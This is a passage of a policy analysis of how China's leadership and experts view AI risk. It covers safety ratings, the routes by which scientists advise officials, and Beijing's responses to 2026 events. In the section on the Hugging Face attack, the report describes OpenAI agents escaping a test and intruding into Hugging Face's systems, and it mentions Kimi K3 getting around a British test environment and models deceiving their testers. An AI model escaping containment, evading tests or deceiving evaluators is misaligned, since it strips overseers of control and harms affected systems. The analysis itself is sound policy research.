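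The plan has four parts, and Tang wrote that he most wanted to emphasise the one on safety. He promised resources on the order of 10 billion, presumably yuan, to work out how a model's internal parts produce its decisions. That is about six times the annualised revenue of Z.ai's model platform in March 2026, and Z.ai has yet to show that it will spend the money. Tang also wrote that research on superintelligence and on aligning it must advance together. He did not say that the company would wait if alignment research fell behind, and he ended the letter by saying that anything short of the summit is failure.

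In September Tang described a small version of the self-improving loop. An agent running on the company's GLM-5.3 model had done most of the work of moving a smaller model onto Chinese-made chips. The job took two weeks and increased throughput 3.2-fold, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news service. Each task the agent finished could help train its successor, though Tang thought full recursive self-improvement was still far off. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November he was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight.

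Other company leaders discuss advanced AI in public. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has recently emphasized safety evaluation and responsible deployment when talking about AGI, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Ding notes in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the leaders of AI teams at Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu held an open discussion of topics including technical trends and where China and the United States stand.

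Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and investor at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital, has come closer to Amodei's position than Tang has. In September 2026, he said that AI capabilities were growing at a frightening pace. He wanted companies to put more effort into testing models and less into extending what they can do, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026).

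### Company commitments and ratings

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the safety pledge in December 2024, and by July 2025 its sponsors listed five more, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE. That month the sponsors also added a promise to take part in international dialogue and broadened the clause on frontier safety to cover misuse in high-risk settings. But they removed the clause's references to agents and robots and did not say which frontier risks they meant. Concordia AI found the companies' accounts of how they carry out the pledge fairly generic.

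Zhipu was also the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in two of the six subjects. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for preventing loss of control and similar disasters.

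| Company | Country of ownership | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
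| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The Chinese companies average 0.74 and the American ones 1.78. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice as large, so nationality explains only part of the result. Z.ai and DeepSeek both scored a D the previous winter and have since fallen.

The reviewers found no published safety framework at any of the three Chinese companies. The framework for open-weight models that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI therefore either came too late for the review or did not count as one. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' scores largely to China's regulations and described leaving existential safety to the government as "complete passivity".

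The index measures how much companies disclose as well as how careful they are, so a company that tests its models thoroughly but doesn't publish the results will score badly. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered the institute's questionnaire. The institute also campaigns on catastrophic risk, so it gives existential safety more weight than a Chinese regulator would. But Zeng Yi was one of the seven reviewers, so the low grades were not purely a foreign judgement.

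Concordia AI tests frontier models itself, and the headlines collected in its *AI Safety in China* summarize its findings for 2026. In May, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold. The autumn briefings describe some changes at companies, including a staged release of GLM-5.3, limits on Kimi's help with cyberattacks and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

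### Routes to the Politburo

A scientist can address the top leaders directly at a Politburo study session. Gao gave the lecture on AI in 2018, and Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the one in April 2025. Three months later, Zheng told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was already showing an ability to improve itself. He said that once it ran its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not spoken publicly on the subject before.

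The Politburo may have heard the same warning in April, but the party does not publish these lectures, and both men made their known warnings after their lectures, Gao by three years and Zheng by three months. Still, the leadership chose two lecturers who took loss of control seriously, or soon came to. Scientists lecture other senior bodies too. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is a translation of a computer scientist's talk on AI to the standing committee of the national legislature.

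Expert committees are a slower route to the leadership. Their members draft texts that ministries can adopt. Xue has chaired the science ministry's committee on AI governance. Zhou now leads the AI safety group of the national standards body, with vice-chairs from state-security and police institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou, whose laboratory tests models for self-replication, is therefore working with people connected to Chen Yixin's ministry.

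Zhou's laboratory gives officials ideas as well as test results. At the Shanghai conference in 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the state planning commission, praised the 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. He spoke at a session organised by the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and confirmed that its founders had government support. The association connects foreign institutes with Chinese experts, but it is not a government agency and has no known power to issue orders.

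Warnings reach a wider official readership through pieces in party publications, such as Zeng's dialogue in January and the *Qiushi* article in November. Scientists and executives also meet leaders privately. In July 2025 Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, met Hinton, Yao and two American technology executives. The official summary mentions safety only in general terms, though Hinton's public speeches that week were largely about loss of control.

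Leaders can also hear reassuring advice through the same channels. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large state-affiliated think tank, acknowledged in a 2025 report that AGI could bring loss of control. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says that CAICT gave the problem a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. An official who read both CAICT and Zeng could reasonably conclude that the experts agreed on the danger but not on how urgent it was.

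### From an expert committee to Xi

The best-documented case of possible influence is the demand that AI remain under human control. Xue's committee included this demand in its ethical norms two years before it appeared in Xi's initiative in almost the same words.

The dates and wording fit, and an official advisory committee is a plausible channel. Scientists had also kept discussing the subject in between. In June 2023 Huang's academy held a full day of talks on frontier safety, and Yao spoke about it more often and more urgently that year.

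None of this shows who put the phrase into Xi's initiative. No published drafting record links the two texts. Diplomats might have borrowed the idea from abroad, where it was common and Britain was preparing its summit on frontier AI. Science ministry officials might also have suggested it to the committee, in which case the experts were repeating an official idea. The experts probably influenced the initiative, but this is unproven, and there is even less evidence that they persuaded Xi the danger was real. He could have approved the principle because nobody would object to it.

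### Advising officials and warning the public

American policy debates often centre on company executives, whereas Chinese governments more often consult academics, according to Sheehan. Chinese business leaders are less eager to shape public debate and less able to do so. This affects what each government hears. The Americans who gave warnings in September had watched unreleased models at work. Xue is a policy scholar, and Zeng supported his warning in *People's Daily* with published research. Zhou, whose laboratory builds and tests models, is closer to the American position.

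An American employee can also appeal to the public without an official's help, as Coxon did. In China, party goals seriously constrain companies and individual scientists, as China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues. Prudent experts avoid contradicting settled policy, but they have considerable freedom where the party has not made up its mind. Zeng's call to slow down a bit suggests that in January 2026 the party had still not decided how fast superintelligence research should go. However, he made the call in a party newspaper, whose editors could have refused to print it.

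American companies are free to warn about AI's risks, but that has not made them willing to pause development alone. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own.

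### Is the alarm meant for foreigners?

Some Americans doubt that China is debating these risks. Thomas Mahnken, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, told a congressional hearing in 2025 of his "suspicion" that "there is no parallel conversation going on" in China. A more careful sceptic could accept that the debate exists but argue that it is staged for foreign audiences. Such a sceptic could note that the China AI Safety and Development Association made its debut at a summit in France, and that talk of shared danger supports Beijing's campaign for a larger role in global AI governance.

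*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives good reason to doubt that these scientists' statements are part of a government plan to mislead foreigners. Most of the statements it collects are in Chinese and appeared on Chinese platforms. Many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. They have mainly influenced opinion inside China. Some experts may still talk about safety partly to join a global circle of technical visionaries, but that is a personal ambition.

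The two versions of Zeng's dialogue support the same conclusion. *People's Daily* printed, for Chinese readers, his examples of models that deceive their testers and the sentence in which he calls loss of control a core risk. *China Daily*, which publishes for foreigners, left both out of its English excerpts but kept his plea to slow down. Its editors may simply have needed to save space, but they probably wouldn't have run the milder version if they had mainly wanted to convince foreigners that China was alarmed.

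## How Beijing reacted to four events in 2026

Chinese officials can choose when to give a speech or publish a framework, but events abroad can force them to respond sooner than they would like. Beijing responded to four developments in 2026: American companies released models with strong hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, American AI executives called for a slowdown, and President Trump discussed AI with Xi in Washington and Shenzhen. Because all four involved Americans, each Chinese response was also a message to a rival.

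### American models that can hack

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and released it gradually, under a programme called Glasswing. The model quickly changed minds in Washington, according to Mallaby's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Since early 2025 the Trump administration had wanted companies to deploy AI as fast as they could. After Mythos, it held back the release of an American model on safety grounds.

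Mallaby's guest, Jordan Schneider, who founded the newsletter ChinaTalk, had the impression in late July that Beijing had not gone through any such change. He said that before Mythos the Trump administration saw AI as a normal technology with a lot of growth ahead of it, and that the Chinese "still don't really believe" it is anything stranger. Seven weeks later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in his essay on AI risks. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he wrote that such models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security across the board.

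Chen evidently believed in the models' abilities. His concern was that foreigners controlled them. A gradual release lets the first users repair their software before attackers get the same tool, but a Chinese power company is unlikely to be among those first users. Chinese developers have used a related argument to promote open-weight models, which any security team can inspect, modify and run for its own defence. However, criminals can also modify these models with little oversight.

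Beijing did less about Mythos than Washington did, but that is weak evidence that China's leaders were less alarmed. The US government could pressure Anthropic, an American company. China has no authority over Anthropic, so it could only strengthen its own networks or help Chinese companies build something comparable.

The episode reveals most about how China's leaders rank the dangers. Chen treated a powerful model as a weapon in a rival's hands, which is how his ministry sees most technology. American officials talk about Chinese models similarly. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called them "dangerous" because hackers were using them, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This kind of alarm gives a government a reason to speed up, so Chen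 could be very frightened of Mythos and still want a Chinese equivalent as soon as possible.

### *Qiushi* on the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No hostile state was involved, so officials could not treat the incident simply as a foreign attack. On 24 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary by Zhong Yan titled "Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?" Zhong began by saying that something humanity had long feared had finally happened.

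The commentary contains a fairly good popular account of how people might lose control of AI. Zhong compared the agents to a student who climbs out of an exam hall and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. In his account, the agents bore no malice and were only removing obstacles to their task. He then retold a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up the Earth's materials, land and energy.

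Zhong concluded from this that developers might make sure everything an AI writes is safe and still fail to make the overall result safe, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. That is a serious problem for China's registration tests, which mostly check a model's answers one at a time. Zhong did not mention those tests and wrote only that people need to think carefully about the goals, permissions and limits they give to AI.

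Zhong also addressed how likely loss of control is, which Chinese official texts seldom do. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, given in Shanghai in 2025, of a 10% to 20% chance that people will lose control of AI completely. He also quoted Yann LeCun, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sided at least partly with Hinton, writing that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction. He did not give a percentage of his own.

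Zhong's answer to the question in his title was American policy. He argued that the European Union regulates so strictly that it holds back innovation, while the United States lets the market lead and gives too little attention to safety. The American approach, he argued, makes AI very likely to run "off the rails", and he presented the Hugging Face attack as proof.

The attack only weakly supports that argument. By Zhong's own account, OpenAI's researchers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety limits to test their hacking ability, and a careful regulator might want a laboratory to run that kind of test. Stricter American rules might have required a more secure test environment, but China's main rules on generative AI would not have. American market policy was also not to blame when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around its British test environment in August.

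Zhong wrote that the response to the risk must never be to refuse to develop or use AI, and that governance should speed up while development continues. He asked the world's leading AI companies to be prudent and add guardrails to their models, and he wanted agents to have defined powers and traceable actions. Most of this repeats Xi's speech of the previous week or the guidelines on agents that regulators had issued in May. Zhong used the incident to illustrate existing policy and did not ask for new policy.

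A web commentary has little authority, so we can't infer Xi's views from this one. But it shows that editors at the party's main journal were willing to tell ordinary readers that AI might escape control, and to cite an expert's alarming estimate. The American setting probably made that easier. An article about a similar escape from a Beijing laboratory would have raised the question of which Chinese official should have prevented it.

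The incident also gave China's AI industry some good publicity. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to analyse the intrusion because American models with tighter restrictions had been less useful. According to Schneider, Hugging Face at first believed the attackers were Chinese and called the FBI, then learned two days later that the attacker was OpenAI's software.

### The calls to slow down

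The Chinese response to Amodei's essay of 12 September was faster and much angrier. On 13 September, *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. Its editors wrote that the essay's real purpose was to hold back China's AI, preserve Washington's technological dominance and shut China out of global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

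Amodei had made this response easy. He asked companies to slow down, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. He wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to cut off its remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told reporters that Beijing found it ironic that Americans were asking for cooperation while limiting the computing power that would make it possible (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

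Beijing might have been rejecting the claim of danger, the proposed remedy or the source of the warnings. Reports that China dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering" suggest that it rejected the claim of danger. The word comes from a foreign ministry press conference, and the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, makes that reading less certain.

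In one question, a Reuters journalist asked Guo about the calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow frontier development and about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. Guo answered in three sentences. He said that AI matters to the well-being of all humanity and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development. He ended by warning that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of good global governance.

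Guo could have meant fear of AI or fear of China, but "confrontation" and "competition" fit the second better because they describe relations between countries. *Global Times* understood him that way too. Its *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) presented the remark as a reply to Amodei's claim about American national security and did not connect it with extinction or runaway agents. A *Global Times* report that People's Daily republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) likewise quoted an expert who called Amodei's remarks about a Chinese lead "hostile" and "groundless".

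The *Global Times* clearly distrusted the American companies' motives. Its investigation, published on 18 September, compared what the companies were asking for with what they were doing. Amodei's essay had appeared one day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. Anthropic had also agreed to buy computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had released a new flagship model that same month. Zhang Xiaorong, a Chinese analyst, said the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers for everyone else.

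Much of this criticism comes from the United States. The reporters quoted David Sacks, a former White House official, who called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the state to write rules in its favour. The companies' conduct does not match their words, but this does not prove that they are insincere, since none of them dares to slow down alone. The timing of the share sale is also ambiguous. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about existential dangers, and such a warning would not usually raise a share price.

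Chinese writers rejected Amodei's plan almost as firmly. They argued that if every company slowed down by the same amount, the Americans would keep their lead, and chip controls would make it harder for China to catch up later. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that established companies could afford stricter tests and outside audits, but newcomers would struggle. These writers were objecting to Amodei's particular plan, and none discussed whether China should accept a slowdown that left it no worse off, such as one that came with access to chips.

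Xi promoted the opposite approach that weekend. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September, he proposed an initiative on open-source AI and offered to set up a shared community for developing it. Once a company has released a model's parameters, nobody can recall them, so it is hard to spread open models widely while holding back frontier AI. Xi had presumably planned the offer long before Amodei published anything, but it shows how much of China's diplomacy depends on AI continuing to spread.

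Chinese commentary was less dismissive of the danger itself. The *Global Times* editors argued that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development", an argument that works only if readers take that risk seriously. Five days later the newspaper's reporters granted that there were "legitimate safety concerns" that the world needed to discuss. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) points to the same combination on a larger scale, with Chen publishing his list of AI dangers as Beijing dismissed the American proposal.

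A third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework also appeared in September. Thorbecke, a columnist at Bloomberg, writes that it describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could go beyond human control. This resembles the recursive self-improvement that worries Pachocki. Thorbecke thinks the English version shows that the drafters had Western readers in mind. But the second version, which Sheehan and Singer judged to be aimed mainly at people in China, also came in English.

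Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, offered a different reason for calm. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". He doesn't speak for the leadership, but if officials share his view, they may accept that the danger exists and still think it doesn't yet apply to China. Thorbecke doubts that this will last. Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, and a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, warns that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways.

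The September reaction is therefore good evidence of how willing Beijing is to slow down, but not of how likely Chinese leaders think a catastrophe is. Washington was also unwilling to slow down. Trump rejected the same proposal, said that "whoever wins AI wins", and went further than Guo by calling the fears exaggerated. Both governments disagreed with the companies that asked for restraint.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

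China and the United States were about to begin talks on AI when Amodei published his essay. They held their first AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

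CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating. The Hugging Face attack shows how the incident channel could help. By Schneider's account, an American company mistook an American accident for a Chinese operation for two days. If the target had been a power grid, the US government might have wanted to retaliate in that time, and a call from Beijing denying involvement could have mattered a great deal.

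The channel has weaknesses. Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, and a laboratory that has lost track of an agent may not tell its own government in time. Thorbecke adds that such a channel works only after something has gone wrong, and that Beijing might not answer. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the Pentagon tried to use a crisis line, but its Chinese counterparts declined the call.

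The two governments used different names for the technology in public. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, according to the White House, both leaders decided to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, China's state news agency, continued to write "AI". Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which is roughly what Xi's diplomats have been asking for. China was more positive, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

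On 11 November Bessent said the two countries had launched the new dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Eight days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed a definition. He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. Judged only by their public remarks in Shenzhen, Xi would probably have seemed the more worried of the two.

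Bessent made the most specific claim about the meeting on American television the next day, when he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese record, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), does not mention this agreement. It contains one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he asks the two countries to coordinate against its security risks and keep it under human control.

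| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue agreed in September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| The channel for incidents | Agreed, with no definition of an incident | Agreed, with no definition of an incident |
| Military decisions, November | Trump and Xi agreed that humans must be involved | No mention |
| Human control of AI in general, November | No mention by Bessent | Xi asked both countries to ensure it |

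Bessent described the military agreement in several ways that differ in meaning. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then spoke of "major military actions", and later of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. The first version would require a person to approve every target a drone selects, while under the last a general could order an offensive and let the drones select the targets.

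The agreement Bessent described may be real even though the Chinese record does not mention it. Official summaries are short, and Xi's general statement about human control could cover military decisions. Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat, had also urged governments at the United Nations in September to be careful with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. But Bessent was listing the achievements of his president's trip, and China's silence does not publicly commit its armed forces to anything.

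A clearer precedent is the November 2024 meeting in Lima, where Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise was narrow and easy to make, because neither country was known to want a computer to start a nuclear war. Bessent's version would also cover conventional war, where a faster machine might decide a battle, so a Chinese general would have much more reason to object to it.

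Both promises concern people who choose to hand a decision to a machine. They would not stop a system from taking control without permission, so a leader who thought loss of control was impossible could still accept them because he feared an accidental war. The summits show that AI is a high enough priority in Beijing for Xi to raise it personally with an American president, but they reveal much less about which AI danger he had in mind.

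### Reactions as bargaining moves

The AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, so the officials discussing runaway agents were working alongside others discussing tariffs. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. In these conditions, a government has reasons both to hide and to exaggerate its fears about AI.

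Suppose Xi privately agreed with Amodei that AI was advancing too fast. If he announced that China would slow down, he would concede something the Americans wanted and get nothing in return. He would do better to denounce the proposal to slow down, point out its hypocrisy and wait for an offer. A leader who thought the idea absurd would also denounce it, so a denunciation alone wouldn't show which view Xi held.

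An observer who is unsure whether China's leadership is alarmed or calm should therefore learn little from the denunciation. For example, an alarmed leadership might have had an 80% chance of reacting as Beijing did, and a calm one a 90% chance. An observer who started at even odds should then lower the probability that the leadership is alarmed from 50% to about 47%. These numbers are invented, but any pair of similar probabilities gives a similarly small change.

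The same caution applies to Chinese statements that sound alarmed. The *Global Times* wrote that excluding China would make loss of control more likely, but it was also asking for China's inclusion. Zhong's commentary ended with a complaint about countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI, a complaint Xi had made about American restrictions a week earlier. Talk of shared danger helps China argue for fewer restrictions and a larger role in writing the rules, whether or not the speaker is afraid.

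American statements deserve the same skepticism. Bessent praised the military agreement in the same interview in which he defended chip limits and said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Amodei made his warning and his request for chip controls in one essay, so Chinese readers were bound to wonder which he cared about more.

None of the four events forced the leadership to choose between safety and a Chinese company. Beijing could condemn OpenAI's carelessness or Anthropic's motives without sacrificing anything at home. Kimi K3's behaviour in the British test came closer to forcing that choice, but the test took place abroad and endangered no one in China. If a Chinese agent escaped and damaged Chinese networks, Beijing's reaction would reveal far more, because officials would have to decide whether to restrict one of the country's best laboratories during a race with the United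 States.

The military agreement is a smaller and earlier test. No joint text was publicly known by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If China's own record of that meeting commits its armed forces to keeping humans in military decisions, Beijing will have accepted a limit on something it controls.

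## The explanation from regime survival, and the opposite conclusion it allows

Several outside analysts attribute China's AI priorities to the Communist Party's determination to stay in power. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's race for AI as inseparable from preserving the party's control. This explanation fits a well-developed theory of how dictators survive, and it accounts for much of what Chinese officials say and regulate. But the same theory could also support the conclusion that China's leaders ought to fear runaway AI more than people in Silicon Valley do.

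### Two threats to a dictator

The political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) argues that every dictatorship has two basic conflicts. The people a dictator rules may revolt, which Svolik calls the problem of authoritarian control. The generals, ministers and party bosses who help him rule may also turn against him, which Svolik calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing.

No independent court can make a dictator keep his promises to his allies. Svolik's article *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who may use his position to take more power at his allies' expense, and allies who may try to deter him by threatening a coup. That threat is still credible in a "contested" dictatorship, but in an "established" one the dictator has become too strong for it to work.

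Svolik wrote before the current AI boom, but his theory extends to it easily. A leader who could lose his freedom or his life along with his office will judge a new technology first by whether it makes revolt or betrayal more likely. AI can make revolt less likely by helping police identify protesters and censors read more posts, but it can make revolt more likely if an enemy uses it to flood the country with forged videos. Within the elite, it could help a leader watch his officials or help one of them plot against him.

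In all these cases a person is using the AI. Crowds, armies and foreign enemies have brought down many governments, but no machine acting on its own has ever done so. A leader who relies on experience will therefore see AI as a tool for ruling and a weapon for his enemies long before he sees it as an independent actor. Chen Yixin's list of six risks fits this pattern, since it begins with political security. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) quotes him as writing that hostile uses of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security".

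The power-sharing problem is much harder to find in Chinese texts, since no official would write that AI might help a general against Xi. But it is a reason to doubt that the leadership has a single attitude to AI. A system that tracked officials' contacts, travel and spending would protect Xi from his colleagues, but also make it harder for them to resist him. In 2012 Svolik gave China as an example of a dictatorship with regular, institutionalised changes of leader. Xi has since taken a third term as party leader, so his colleagues now have more reason to worry about such a system.

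### "AI-tocracy"

The best evidence that AI helps the Chinese state keep control comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an economics study of facial recognition. It examines whether police bought the technology in response to unrest, whether the technology reduced later unrest, and whether the purchases helped the companies that sold it.

The economists first combined several sets of records. They took records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. Of about 3 million government contracts, they picked out the 28,023 that were between facial-recognition companies and the police or other public security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. The economists used software registrations and export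 deals to see what the companies went on to produce.

The economists then compared purchases across prefectures, the administrative level below the province, in each quarter of the year. Their basic model was:

*AI*(*i*, *t*+1) = *β* × *Unrest*(*i*, *t*) + *α*(*t*) + *γ*(*i*) + *δ*(*t*) × *X*(*i*) + *ε*(*i*, *t*)

Here *i* is the prefecture and *t* the quarter. The term *α* accounts for anything that affected the whole country in that quarter, and *γ* for lasting differences between prefectures. *X* is local conditions such as economic output and population, whose effect *δ* can change over time, and *ε* is whatever remains unexplained. The important number is *β*, which measures how much more facial recognition the police bought in the quarter after unrest.

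The effect was modest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation (*β* ≈ 0.20). One standard deviation of unrest was about 18 events, and prefectures averaged between two and three per quarter, so a single protest changed purchases very little.

Unrest and purchases might also rise together for another reason, such as a local boom that brings both labour disputes and tax revenue. The economists therefore looked at unrest that resulted from the weather, which police budgets cannot influence. They used a statistical procedure to choose the most useful predictors from 18 weather variables and their combinations. The best was local thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Weather alone predicted little, presumably because a storm can stop a protest only if someone has planned one. When the economists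 counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted, *β* rose to between 0.35 and 0.38, which supports the view that unrest causes the purchases.

To test whether the technology worked, they compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually brings unrest. This weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no difference, so the effect probably wasn't due to these places simply being more modern. Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

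The companies gained too. The economists looked at each company's first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years after such a contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers such as shops. Companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, and the economists found no sign that rival companies suffered.

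According to the results, unrest leads to purchases, which lead to better products, which help the police prevent unrest. A government in this loop has good reason to like AI. The economists are careful not to say that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. They also regard most of the new software as small inventions rather than breakthroughs.

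The study is less informative about frontier AI. A facial-recognition system from 2018 matched faces and could not pursue a goal across a computer network. The main analysis also covers only contracts with local governments, not those with central and provincial authorities. We can infer that local police found a narrow kind of AI useful, but not that the Politburo is relaxed about a model that can hack.

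### How AI can mislead or weaken a ruler

AI can also cause trouble for rulers who depend on it, even if it stays under human control. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) classes China among the "informational autocracies", governments that rely more on managing information than on open repression. It considers two opposite effects of that strategy. Censorship and surveillance may hold back research, but better AI improves surveillance, which generates more data for AI. Beraja and colleagues found that the helpful effect was stronger in facial recognition, where police data are unusually valuable. That effect may be weaker for language models, which need varied, candid writing more than pictures of faces.

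The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* raises a similar problem for Xi's plans. Xi wants AI to develop quickly, but the party's tendency to overregulate and insist on ideological conformity may slow it down, and the party may be unable to tolerate AI's unforeseen effects.

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the greater danger is bad decisions. In the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he describes a dictatorship as a network that sends all its information to one centre. The people at the centre of the Soviet Union could not process that much information, and they made disastrous economic decisions. AI might process it for a dictatorship's leaders, which is why some people expect AI to favour dictatorships. Harari objects that the AI will still make mistakes, and that a dictatorship using it, a system he calls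 "Leninist AI", has no free press, independent courts or real elections to correct them.

A model used to gauge the public mood for a ruler might be trained on reports from officials who are afraid to deliver bad news and posts from citizens who are afraid of the police. It could then produce very confident reports that everyone is happy. More computing power would not help, because people never wrote their complaints down. The ruler might lose power because of this error, even though the AI had no goal of its own and no enemy had tampered with it.

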